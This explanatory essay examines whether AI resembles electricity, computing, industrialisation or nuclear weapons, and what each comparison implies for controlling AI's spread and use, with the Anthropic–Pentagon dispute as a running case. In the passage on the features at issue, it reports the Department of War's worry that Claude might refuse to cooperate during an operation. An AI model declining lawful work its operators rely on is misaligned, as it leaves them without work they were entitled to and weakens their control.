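# Is AI like electricity, computing or industrialisation, and can its spread be controlled?

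## What the comparisons claim and what control means

People often use comparisons to argue about artificial intelligence (AI) policy. Some call AI a general-purpose technology, like electricity or computing. Others liken it to the atomic bomb, or to industrialisation, which changed whole economies. Each comparison implies a view about whether anyone can hold AI back, who could do it, and when.

A contract dispute in early 2026 gave these comparisons practical importance. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted Claude, Anthropic's language model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete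 Hegseth threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act. He announced the designation on 27 February. The California court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under another statute. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it.

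The quarrel led commentators to argue about what kind of thing AI is. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, compared it to nuclear weapons. Dwarkesh Patel replied in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that AI is closer to industrialisation.

### One technology, or a whole transformation

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave "general-purpose technology" its usual definition in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). Such a technology is used in many sectors, keeps improving long after it first appears, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. A better engine, for example, makes it more worthwhile to design a better loom. In their model, *z* is the quality of the general technology and *T* is the quality of a user industry's own technology. The third criterion then means that a rise in *z*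 increases the return on raising *T*. The effect also works in the other direction, since an industry with better machinery of its own will pay more for a better engine.

Steam meets all three criteria. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 was used mainly to pump water out of mines. James Watt's improvements cut its coal consumption and let it turn mill machinery, and lighter high-pressure engines later made railways possible. Electricity powered lamps first and then motors, which led manufacturers to rearrange their factories. Computers were first used to calculate artillery tables and later to run payrolls and telephones. Chips grew cheaper and denser for decades, and programmers wrote software that nobody had foreseen.

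The category has no clear boundary. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar counted about two dozen such technologies in *Economic Transformations* (2005), beginning with the domestication of plants. More importantly, very little follows from the definition about whether a technology can be controlled. It implies that much of the inventing happens outside the firms that make the technology, without their planning or seeing it. But semiconductors were one of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own examples, and a handful of firms make the most advanced ones today. Anyone who argues that nobody can hold AI back because it is a general-purpose technology needs another premise about what such technologies share besides wide use.

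Industrialisation is broader than any single technology. It is the shift of a whole economy from farm and hand work to machine production, with the changes in growth, work, cities and state power that came with it. Steam was one of the technologies involved, and a late one. Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford, which opened in 1771, ran on water power, and the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam added little to British growth before 1830. By then many other changes had begun. Mill hands worked by the clock, and by the 1851 census more than half the people of England and Wales lived in towns. Output per person kept rising from one generation to the next, which had rarely happened before. The state also took on new work, such as inspecting factories, for which Parliament created inspectors in 1833.

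"AI is like electricity" and "AI is like industrialisation" could both be true if AI turned out to be a technology that helps drive a larger transformation, as the steam engine did. The choice between them still matters for control, because a government can target a technology's makers, parts and buyers, while a transformation has no maker to target. Parliament could forbid merchants to export spinning machines, and it passed laws about what went on in the mills, but it had no way to forbid industrialisation itself. The atomic bomb differs from both because it is a single kind of device with one purpose, and governments built it and have kept control of it.

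### Spread, use and course

The word "control" causes as much confusion as the comparisons do, because people use it for three different things.

Control of spread means deciding who can obtain a technology, as Britain did when it banned the export of various textile machines between 1774 and 1843. Control of use means deciding what people may do with a technology they already have. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. Control of a technology's course means deciding how fast and in what direction it changes society. The US Rural Electrification Act of 1936 did this on a modest scale by providing federal loans for power lines to farms that private utilities had passed over.

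Failure at one of these is weak evidence of failure at another. The major powers of the Second World War all had gas, so nobody had controlled its spread among them, and yet they hardly used it on European battlefields. (Historians tend to give fear of retaliation at least as much credit as the treaty.)

The Anthropic dispute was about how Claude was used. US defence and intelligence agencies had been running Claude since 2024, and nobody proposed to take it away from them because of who they were. Anthropic's control rested on a contract clause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no technical means of enforcing that clause and could not see directly how the department used the model. The department still found this weak form of control intolerable.

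Anthropic also tries to control spread. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, and had argued for export controls on chips. His case against domestic surveillance was partly about AI's course. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can automatically assemble those scattered records into a picture of each person's life, for everyone at once. He argued that the law has not caught up. On that view, the contract clause was a stopgap to slow one particular change until Congress dealt with it.

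It also matters who does the controlling. A restriction that a company places on a government and a statute that binds them both are each control of use. People who want one of these often distrust the other, and for that reason alone they will answer "can AI be controlled?" differently.

### Arguing from an earlier case

AI is compared to many things besides electricity, the bomb and industrialisation. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, catalogued 55 comparisons, including brains, aliens, slaves, forklifts and environmental pollutants, and sorted them by theme: what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, and what unintended effects it has. Electricity, the bomb and industrialisation all fall under how people use AI, where Maas lists a "generally enabling technology", a "critical strategic asset" and a "new economic paradigm". "Agent"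 and "autonomous system" fall under how AI works. Someone who starts by comparing AI to electricity or the bomb therefore leaves out the question of what the system does when nobody is directing it.

Maas holds that an analogy cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose. That seems right for a metaphor that someone uses to get a subject across. It is too generous once somebody draws a conclusion from the comparison, because then there is an argument, and its premises can be false. The argument usually has this form:

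1. Governments managed (or failed) to control some earlier technology.
2. They managed (or failed) because the technology had a certain feature.
3. AI has the same feature.
4. So governments can (or cannot) control AI.

Critics mostly dispute the claim that AI has the feature, but the claim that the feature explains the earlier outcome deserves at least as much suspicion. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) that a likeness supports a prediction only if, in the earlier case, the shared properties were causally connected to the property being predicted.

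Blinding lasers show how hard that connection is to establish. States agreed in 1995 to ban them as weapons. Maas reports the argument that dwelling on the horror of the injuries helped campaigners, and that the same approach did less for the campaign against "killer robots". But armies also gave up very little when they renounced blinding lasers, and the ban did not affect lasers in surgery or industry. Opponents of autonomous weapons need to make the harm more vivid if horror brought about the laser ban, but vividness will not help them much if the ban succeeded because armies gave up so little. The failure with killer robots suggests that it matters how much armies have to give up. The ban on antipersonnel mines, which armies did value, suggests that other factors matter too, although the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. With so few cases, and so many differences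 between them, nobody can be very sure.

The Rockefeller Foundation recalls a much graver dispute of this kind, the Johnson administration's debate over Vietnam in 1965. Advisers who wanted to send troops pointed to Korea. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had already answered that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, and that neither was true of South Vietnam. He could reject the comparison without denying that the two wars looked alike, because South Vietnam lacked the conditions that had made the Korean outcome possible.

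Another common mistake is to use "control" to mean stopping a technology's spread in the premise and regulating it in the conclusion. Governments did not stop electricity from spreading, and few tried, but they do regulate its voltage, its wiring and often its price.

The two courts in the Anthropic case show how much a conclusion can depend on which feature one picks. Both had the same underlying facts but applied different statutes. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the statute before the California court defines a supply chain risk by what an "adversary" might do, whereas the one before the appeals court covers what "any person" might do. The broader wording allowed the majority to uphold the exclusion without finding any malice in the company. Anthropic therefore wins if the test is intent but loses if it is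 the capacity to disrupt. These are legal definitions, not historical analogies, but the choice of feature affects an analogy's conclusion in the same way.

### The features at issue

Arguments that compare AI with earlier technologies rely mostly on seven features. Of these, inputs, copying and the number of producers matter mainly for controlling a technology's spread, visibility for controlling its use, and speed for controlling its course. The features can support different conclusions, and a technology may have a feature at one stage and lose it at the next.

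- Whether the technology needs scarce inputs that someone can trace. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few plants can make and which inspectors can measure. An input or step with so few suppliers that a government can watch it or cut it off is a chokepoint.
- How easily people can copy the knowledge. A drawing or a computer file travels at almost no cost, while a craftsman's skill travels only with the craftsman. Having a copy is also different from being able to use it. For that a country needs engineers, firms and institutions, which economists call its absorptive capacity.
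- How many producers there are. A government can bargain with three firms, or lean on them. With thirty, somebody will sell. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised its concerns.
- What civilians lose if a country abstains. Giving up blinding lasers cost nobody an industry. Giving up electric power would have cost most of them.
- How visible use is. Seismographs can pick up a nuclear test from another continent. A query to a language model on a classified network leaves nothing for an outsider to detect, and in the Pentagon's case the outsiders included the model's own maker.
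- How fast the technology spreads. Legislatures take years to act, and they usually act after the harm has shown itself. A technology that arrives over several decades gives them time for both.
- Whether the technology acts by itself. The Department of War told the appeals court that lives might be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that worry reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges did not need to suppose that Anthropic would intervene, since on their reasoning the way the company had trained the model was enough. No war ministry ever dropped a supplier of steam engines for fear that the engine would decline an order. Export bans and rules of use are addressed to people, and it is not obvious whom they should address when the system takes the step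 on its own.

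## The view that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or computing

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known recent statement of this view. They play down the idea that AI acts by itself and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They mean that it will change society as those did, over decades, and that people and institutions will decide much of how that happens.

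The comparison is older than their essay. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, popularised the line "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 talk, and by January 2020 a Google search for it returned about 37,000 results, as Ding and Dafoe noted in *Engines of Power* (2021). In Project Syndicate's *The Boring Truth About AI*, Amar Bhidé argued that transformative technologies from the steam engine to mRNA vaccines developed slowly through the efforts of a great many people, and that nobody could have commanded the process from above.

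Bhidé finds this reassuring, but others who use the same label are worried. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) also calls AI a general-purpose technology, but warns that the number of private companies involved makes it harder to regulate than nuclear weapons or the internet, both of which began inside government. Bhidé and the Federation both believe that no single authority can control AI as governments controlled nuclear weapons.

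### Does AI meet the definition?

A general-purpose technology is one that is widely used, keeps improving, and leads to further invention in the industries that use it. Most attempts to test AI against this definition date from before 2025 and measured systems much weaker than today's, so they are best read as history.

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, tested each criterion on deep learning, the technique of training many-layered networks on large datasets that underlies modern AI. They took about 134,000 computer-science papers from a public archive and picked out roughly 15,000 on deep learning using a topic model, which finds clusters of words that tend to occur together. For improvement, they measured growth in deep learning's share of all the papers, which rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards. For breadth, they looked at the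 separate subjects within computer science and found that the share rose in virtually all of them. For further invention, they used citations and found that in most subjects, deep-learning papers made up a larger share of the most-cited quarter of papers than of all papers.

Deep learning passed all three tests, but a method that was merely fashionable could have passed them too. The "fields" were all branches of computer science, so the study could not show that farmers or insurers had found a use for the technique. A rise in the number of papers is more direct evidence of interest than of improvement, and Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that citations might reflect attention.

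Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis addressed part of this problem in *Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?* (2023) by comparing machine learning with other emerging technologies. They used online job advertisements, reasoning that a technology with many uses will appear in the skills that many industries hire for. They found that machine learning, together with related data-science skills, was more likely than the other technologies to qualify as general-purpose.

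Whether AI looks like a general-purpose technology in patent data depends a good deal on how AI is defined. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (2022), Kerstin Hötte and colleagues applied four existing methods for identifying AI patents to US patents from 1990 to 2019. Depending on the method, between 3% and 17% of all patents counted as AI. The patents identified by a narrow keyword search showed the strongest growth and the widest spread across fields, while the broadest method produced the weakest results.

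Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, looked at work instead of research in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), whose title puns on the name of OpenAI's models. Using the US government's database of what each occupation involves, they had people and, separately, GPT-4 judge whether a language model could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. They called such tasks "exposed", and estimated that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and about 19% had at least half. A model alone could speed up about 15% of tasks, but adding software that others might build on it raised the figure to around half. That gap is the study's best evidence for the third criterion, because most of the potential depended on complementary products that did not exist yet. But the study judged only what could happen, and did not estimate whether or when anyone would build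 the software.

For *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* (2025), Kunal Handa and colleagues at Anthropic examined about four million conversations with Claude. In about 36% of occupations, people appeared to use Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks, although coding and writing made up nearly half of all use. The data cover only Anthropic's customers, and the researchers inferred occupations from what people asked.

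The studies provide decent evidence that AI has broad uses, and few people now dispute that it keeps improving. The evidence is weakest on the third criterion, which is also the one that made Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory interesting. The studies measure it only indirectly, using citations, patents and exposed tasks as proxies for new inventions in the industries that use AI.

### From invention to diffusion

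Narayanan and Kapoor's main contribution is an account of why a general-purpose technology should take decades to change an economy. They divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person or firm's decision to use a product. The last stage is diffusion, a term they use more narrowly than usual to mean the changes in organisations, laws and norms that let people get the full benefit.

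In a slide talk with the same title as the essay, Narayanan gave the example of a code editor built around a language model. The language model is the invention, and the editor is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves, and eventually people may expect software tailored to each of them. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives a similar example from law, in which a better model makes a better research tool possible, and somebody must then persuade law firms to buy it.

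Each stage has its own speed limit. DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers had to learn from real roads. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra sums up the argument as two causes of delay: developers have to wait for failures to learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. Much business knowledge is also unwritten or secret, so developers cannot simply add it to the training data.

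Adoption is slow for different reasons, above all where mistakes are dangerous. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, repeats the essay's example of a sepsis-prediction tool from the health-records company Epic. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Diffusion can be slower still, because it often needs many parties to change at once. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

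Instant access to a product is weak evidence that people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on a given day. They also said that a disappointing new model should not count for their view, nor a breakthrough against it, because their view is about what happens after a capability exists.

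That is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test in the short run. Evidence against it would have to show that one of the stages no longer takes much time. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, claims to have found such a stage. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that turning a general model into a reliable product takes a lot of hand-written code. The reply points out that AI systems now write much of that code, including about 90% of the code for Anthropic's own programming tool. This seriously weakens the case for slow innovation, but not for slow adoption and diffusion, since a hospital does not retrain its staff any faster when AI writes its software.

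According to the same reply, slow adoption "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". That seems right about what AI will eventually amount to, but the point matters less for control, because how quickly institutions absorb a technology largely determines how long governments have to react.

The authors concede that their thesis is more likely to fail if AI systems learn to improve their own successors, although they expect limits outside the systems to hold even then. The thesis is also partly advice. Second Thoughts reduces the essay to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that AI will not become so capable so quickly that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI, which the comparison with electricity does not guarantee.

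### Diffusion and national power

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to the rivalry between states. He argues that the gains from a general-purpose technology arrive late and are spread over many industries, so the country that gets ahead is the one that uses the technology most widely. It needs above all a system for training large numbers of ordinary engineers, which matters more than having brilliant laboratories. Ding criticises the view that a country gets ahead by inventing first and taking the profits of a fast-growing new industry.

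Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, yet the United States became the leading economy. He credits this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts, and to the mechanical engineers who could work with them. Japanese firms overtook American ones in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but Japan's economy never overtook that of the United States, because American businesses computerised more widely. Three cases, each with many other causes, cannot settle the matter, but they count against the assumption that whoever builds the best AI model will gain the economic lead.

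Ding and Dafoe had earlier worked out a military version of the theory, which they call a "general-purpose military transformation". In their account, a general-purpose technology improves armed forces directly through a wide range of applications, most of them undramatic, and indirectly by raising the productivity of the factories that supply them. The largest effects come only after decades.

Their main case is electricity. The French used searchlights during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and other armies and navies soon bought them for forts and ships. Electrical instruments let one officer aim and fire all of a ship's guns together, and about half the British battle fleet had this system by 1914. Mass armies used telegraphs to coordinate, and with the arrival of radio they also began to intercept and jam radio signals. No single device accounts for the change, which took until the Second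 World War to spread across the services.

Ding and Dafoe derive from this what they call the industrial dependency hypothesis, which holds that a general-purpose technology favours armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it, because that industry has the talent and makes most of the improvements. Russia is their example of a country without such an industry. Its forces were the first to jam enemy radio signals in combat, in 1904, but the country's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930, and its military never fully benefited from electrification.

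Russia lagged in many things, so its weakness in electricity might have had nothing to do with electricity being general-purpose. To check, Ding and Dafoe compare electrification with the submarine, which arrived in the same period and was just as disruptive but had few uses. If Russia's problem was poor organisation or lack of money, it should have lagged in both. If their theory is right, it should have kept up much better in submarines. It might have done so because a navy can buy finished submarines from abroad, which isn't possible with an electrical industry. In 1904 Russia bought a submarine from the American builder Simon Lake and ordered three more from the German firm Krupp.

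The comparison is clever but imperfect. Submarines ran on electric batteries when submerged, as Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, so the submarine was partly an application of electricity. The comparison also covers only two countries, which is a small sample.

Ding and Dafoe's theory puts them at odds with others who call AI general-purpose. Daniel Drezner has argued that such technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards and so even out the balance of power. Michael Horowitz has described the same possibility for AI if commercial firms continue to lead its development, though he notes that the cost of computing might prevent this. Ding and Dafoe answer that a country can own a dynamo without having electrified. On their account, a government that fails to stop the spread of AI loses less than it fears, because its rivals must still build the absorptive capacity to use it. By the same reasoning,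 a government that restricts AI at home loses national power.

### Is the category too loose?

Economic historians have doubted whether "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. Alexander Field called it one of the most successful memes in his discipline in *Does Economic History Need GPTs?* (2008). He compared published lists of such technologies and found that almost all include steam, electricity and information technology but differ on much of the rest. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's list of about two dozen includes the aeroplane and the factory system, although a factory is a way of organising work. Ding and Dafoe take much of their definition from Lipsey and his co-authors but exclude the aeroplane because it has too few uses.

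A worse problem is that people tend to identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight. Someone applying the criteria in 1750 would have rejected the steam engine, because it was used only to pump water. In the late 1940s a US Commerce Department survey estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the country's needs. If technologies join the list only after they have transformed the economy, the list is not evidence that general-purpose technologies transform economies, and it omits similar technologies that failed to do so.

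Clifford Bekar, Kenneth Carlaw and Richard Lipsey replied to the critics in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018). They define the category by a technology's characteristics, such as how many uses it has, rather than by its effect on growth. Crafts's finding that steam added little to British growth before 1830 therefore does not rule steam out. They also accept that the category will have borderline cases, as most useful categories do, and that a technology may acquire the necessary features only as it develops.

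Defining general-purpose technologies by their technical features alone preserves the category, but the category loses much of what people wanted from it. Calling AI a general-purpose technology then no longer implies a productivity boom, or a forty-year delay before one. Anyone who expects either has to argue for it from the particular features that AI shares with electricity or computing.

### What the view implies for control

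In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the spread of AI is harder to control than that of nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, they write, but governments could more or less enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no physical equivalent for AI. Its main techniques are public, and rival states can match frontier models within months. A government that seriously wanted to stop the spread would have to restrict open-weight models, license new releases and limit who may use capable models over the internet. It might then have to do much the same for the next powerful digital technology, whereas the nuclear regime did not need rebuilding every few years.

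The breadth of the technology matters here mainly because a restriction aimed at a few criminals also falls on everyone who uses the same model for something harmless. Lauren Kahn and Horowitz reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 op-ed, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

Kapoor and Narayanan are open to some restrictions. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it targets harms nobody has yet seen, burdens people who did not cause them, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They consider export controls on chips modest by that standard, and they think well-designed tests before release could give defenders useful time. Their opponents also want to gain time, so the disagreement is largely about how valuable a delay of a few months would be, which depends on what the new models can do and how defenders would use the time.

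On this view, slow diffusion gives society time to adapt without restricting AI. That is plausible for jobs and institutions, since legislators can watch how firms reorganise and respond. Slow diffusion offers much less protection against deliberate misuse, because a criminal can use a new tool without retraining a workforce or satisfying a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this. For misuse, they argue separately that defenders can use AI too and that governments should invest in resilience.

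The view also implies that rules should apply where AI is used. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that earlier development matters much less. Their example is medicine, where malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation already discourage doctors from handing a diagnosis to a chatbot. Regulating use works well where deployment is a distinct event in a setting that somebody already supervises. It works less well when an AI company lets its newest model write and run code on the company's own network, because the model is then in use before any customer or regulator has seen it.

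### Electricity and computing are different models

People often group electricity and computing together as comparisons for AI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance*, for example, classes even artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the mental work people do) as an information technology. It likens the effect of such AI on flows of information to that of electricity or the first digital computers. But the two comparisons lead to different conclusions about controlling AI.

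Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying part of Manhattan in 1882. A power company owns the wires and reads the meter, so it can charge for current, ration it or cut a customer off. Many towns had a single supplier because a second set of wires down the same street is usually a waste of money. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin let state commissions regulate electric companies' rates and service, and other states followed.

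This gave governments firm control over price and terms of service, but little control over use, since a meter measures how much electricity a customer uses and not what it is used for. Regulation also did not hold back the spread of electricity. A regulated utility generally has to serve any paying customer in its area, which is close to the opposite of nonproliferation.

Computing nearly became a utility too. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day be organised as a public utility, and during the 1960s firms sold time on shared mainframes over telephone lines. The US Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry in 1966 and eventually decided not to regulate data processing. Cheap microprocessors then let users have their own computers, which no supplier could switch off. Software was even harder to control, because anyone could copy it.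 In 1976 Bill Gates complained in an open letter that most of the hobbyists using his company's first product had not paid for it.

AI served from data centres looks more like electricity. The company keeps the model on its own machines, bills by the amount of text processed and can disconnect a customer, as Anthropic did with firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. It has more control than a power company over how customers use the service, because it can usually read their requests and refuse some of them, though the classified networks in the Pentagon dispute were an exception. But disconnecting a customer is less effective than cutting off their electricity, because AI customers don't depend on a local supplier's wires. A firm that loses access to one model can often switch to another, perhaps in another country.

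Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, likens AI to the electricity grid and stresses how cheaply a trained model can serve millions more users. This conflates the cost of copying a model with the cost of running it. Copying costs almost nothing, as with any software, but every answer uses chips and power, so serving more users takes more resources, as it does with electricity. Cheap copying makes controls on AI easier to evade, although the cost of running a model makes them easier to impose.

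Open-weight models are closer to software. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with a copy can remove the restrictions. Open-weight models also resemble the private dynamos that many factories and hotels ran around 1900, because no supplier controls how the owner uses them. But the largest models need servers that few households or small firms can afford, so many users rent the hardware from a cloud company. That company could in principle meter or refuse the computing, though it does not control the published weights.

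A government could therefore treat the leading companies somewhat like utilities and still have little control over models that anyone can download. How much this matters depends on how far those models lag behind the leading companies' models, which Kapoor and Narayanan put at a few months at most. If they are right, a government that controls the suppliers can control each new capability only briefly, until downloadable models catch up.

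## The view that AI is a strategic weapon that states must hold

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is about power more than economics, and the heads of AI companies have done a lot to popularise it. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei recommends *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a history of the Manhattan Project, to his staff, and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, one of the project's physicists. When people ask Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, how to regulate AI, he often mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval published in Russian, collects these remarks and argues that the comparison is misleading.

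Others think it is the best comparison available. Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, preferred it to comparisons with electrification and the Industrial Revolution. He thought AI posed similar systemic risks, and that its early years showed the same brinkmanship and weak institutions.

### Thompson's argument

Ben Thompson turned the comparison against the people who make it. In January 2026 Amodei had said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published that March during the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Thompson asked what would follow if this were literally true. His argument has five steps:

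1. Laws and contracts hold only where somebody has the force to back them.
2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what even a superpower can do. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea.
3. AI is becoming a capability of this kind.
4. No government will let a private company keep independent control of such a capability.
5. So either Anthropic leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government destroys the company or removes Amodei.

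Thompson offers this as a description of how states behave. He wrote that he did not want Anthropic destroyed, and in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) he declined to endorse the Pentagon's conduct. Not everyone read the column that way. Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, called it a "full-throated case for fascism", while the blogger John Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations. Thompson does want elected officials to hold this power and Congress to pass new surveillance laws, but someone could deplore how states behave and still expect them to behave as he describes.

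The fourth step seems too strong. Governments sometimes tolerate private control of things that armies need. In 2022 Musk refused to switch on Starlink, his satellite internet service, near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack, and the following year the Pentagon signed a contract with his company. This is a mild case, because the attack was not an American operation. Neither of the outcomes Thompson allowed for describes the Anthropic dispute, in which the US government turned to other suppliers and one of its two attempts to blacklist the company failed in court. Thompson could fairly reply that today's models are too weak to test his prediction, since he says they do not yet rival the US military. But then his argument rests on a forecast about AI that he borrows from Amodei.

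Amodei's position is more qualified than the North Korea remark suggests. In a later essay he wrote that AI is, for now, best compared to cars, aeroplanes or drugs, which private firms make and sell under strict regulation. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, reports in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Amodei said the most powerful systems may be close to resembling weaponisable nuclear material. Daalder thinks governments should already control AI as they control nuclear technology.

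Thompson takes the nuclear comparison seriously, but his argument is about controlling how AI is used, and he does not think the state should try to stop it from spreading. He grants that nobody can track a model's weights as they can track the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. He thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI, so he favours open models. He would also let China buy chips a generation or two behind the best. If AI matters as much as the bomb and China cannot have it, he argues, China has a reason to destroy the Taiwanese factories that make the most advanced chips, so that nobody else has it either. Few people reason this way about nuclear weapons themselves, though the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that their gradual spread might make war less likely.

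### A state project

Two years earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had gone further than Thompson. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also predicted that the leading laboratories would merge, nominally by choice, that Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that democracies would form a coalition.

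One of his reasons is secrecy. He thinks that no startup can withstand the espionage superintelligence would attract, and that developing it privately therefore amounts to handing it to the Chinese Communist Party. He also wants a proper chain of command, because "you can't have random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". Finally, he expects AI to start improving itself very quickly at some point, and thinks only a government could manage the dangers and confusion that would follow.

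Some officials liked the idea. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, September 2026), Rebecca Gibbons recalls that a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. Yet when she wrote, the heads of private companies still decided which models to release.

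Money may be one reason. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or a few tens of billions in today's money, and the government paid for it from the start. TBPN Digest reports Thompson's argument that AI needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, which companies can raise only by selling to everyone. A government could direct these companies without funding them fully, but if it cut off their other customers to keep the technology secret, it would have to replace the lost revenue.

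*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, questions whether secrecy requires a state project. Advanced AI might be an input that thousands of industries combine with their own tools and knowledge. Most military technology already works like this. An air force can keep the coating on a stealth aircraft secret without taking over the chemical industry. This is a good answer to the worry about espionage if AI does develop that way, but it doesn't address the worry about command, since a chief executive could misuse a powerful system that nobody had stolen.

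### Nonproliferation for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the Center for AI Safety's director Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang also reason from the nuclear case, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. They argue that China would not stand by while the United States built a decisive advantage, and that each power would sabotage the other's attempt. They hope this threat will deter both from trying.

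Their nonproliferation proposals deal mainly with terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and would protect model weights from theft. Developers would build safeguards into their models and check who was using the dangerous capabilities. Rival powers could cooperate on this because none of them gains if a terrorist group acquires an engineered virus. The United States and the Soviet Union backed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for a similar reason, even though they had nuclear missiles aimed at each other.

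Under the nuclear system, states without the bomb promise not to build one, and in return they may have civilian nuclear technology. The system depends on measurement, with IAEA inspectors comparing the material a state declares with what they find. Their benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

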